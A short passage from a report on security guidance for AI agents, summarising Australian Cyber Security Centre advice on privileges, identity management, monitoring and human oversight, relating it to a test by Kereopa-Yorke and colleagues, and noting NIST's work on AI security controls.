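Newer guidance focuses on agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and its international partners advise organisations to introduce agents gradually, limit them to low-risk tasks, and enforce strict privileges, strong identity management, continuous monitoring and human oversight. Strict privileges and identity management would both rule out the shared session with write access in Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues' test. Screening suppliers against a list of barred owners may not count as a low-risk task.

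The US standards agency NIST is also adapting its general security controls for AI systems. It published a concept paper in August 2025, then an outline for systems that make predictions. It asked for initial comments on that outline by 13 February 2026, before a first public draft.
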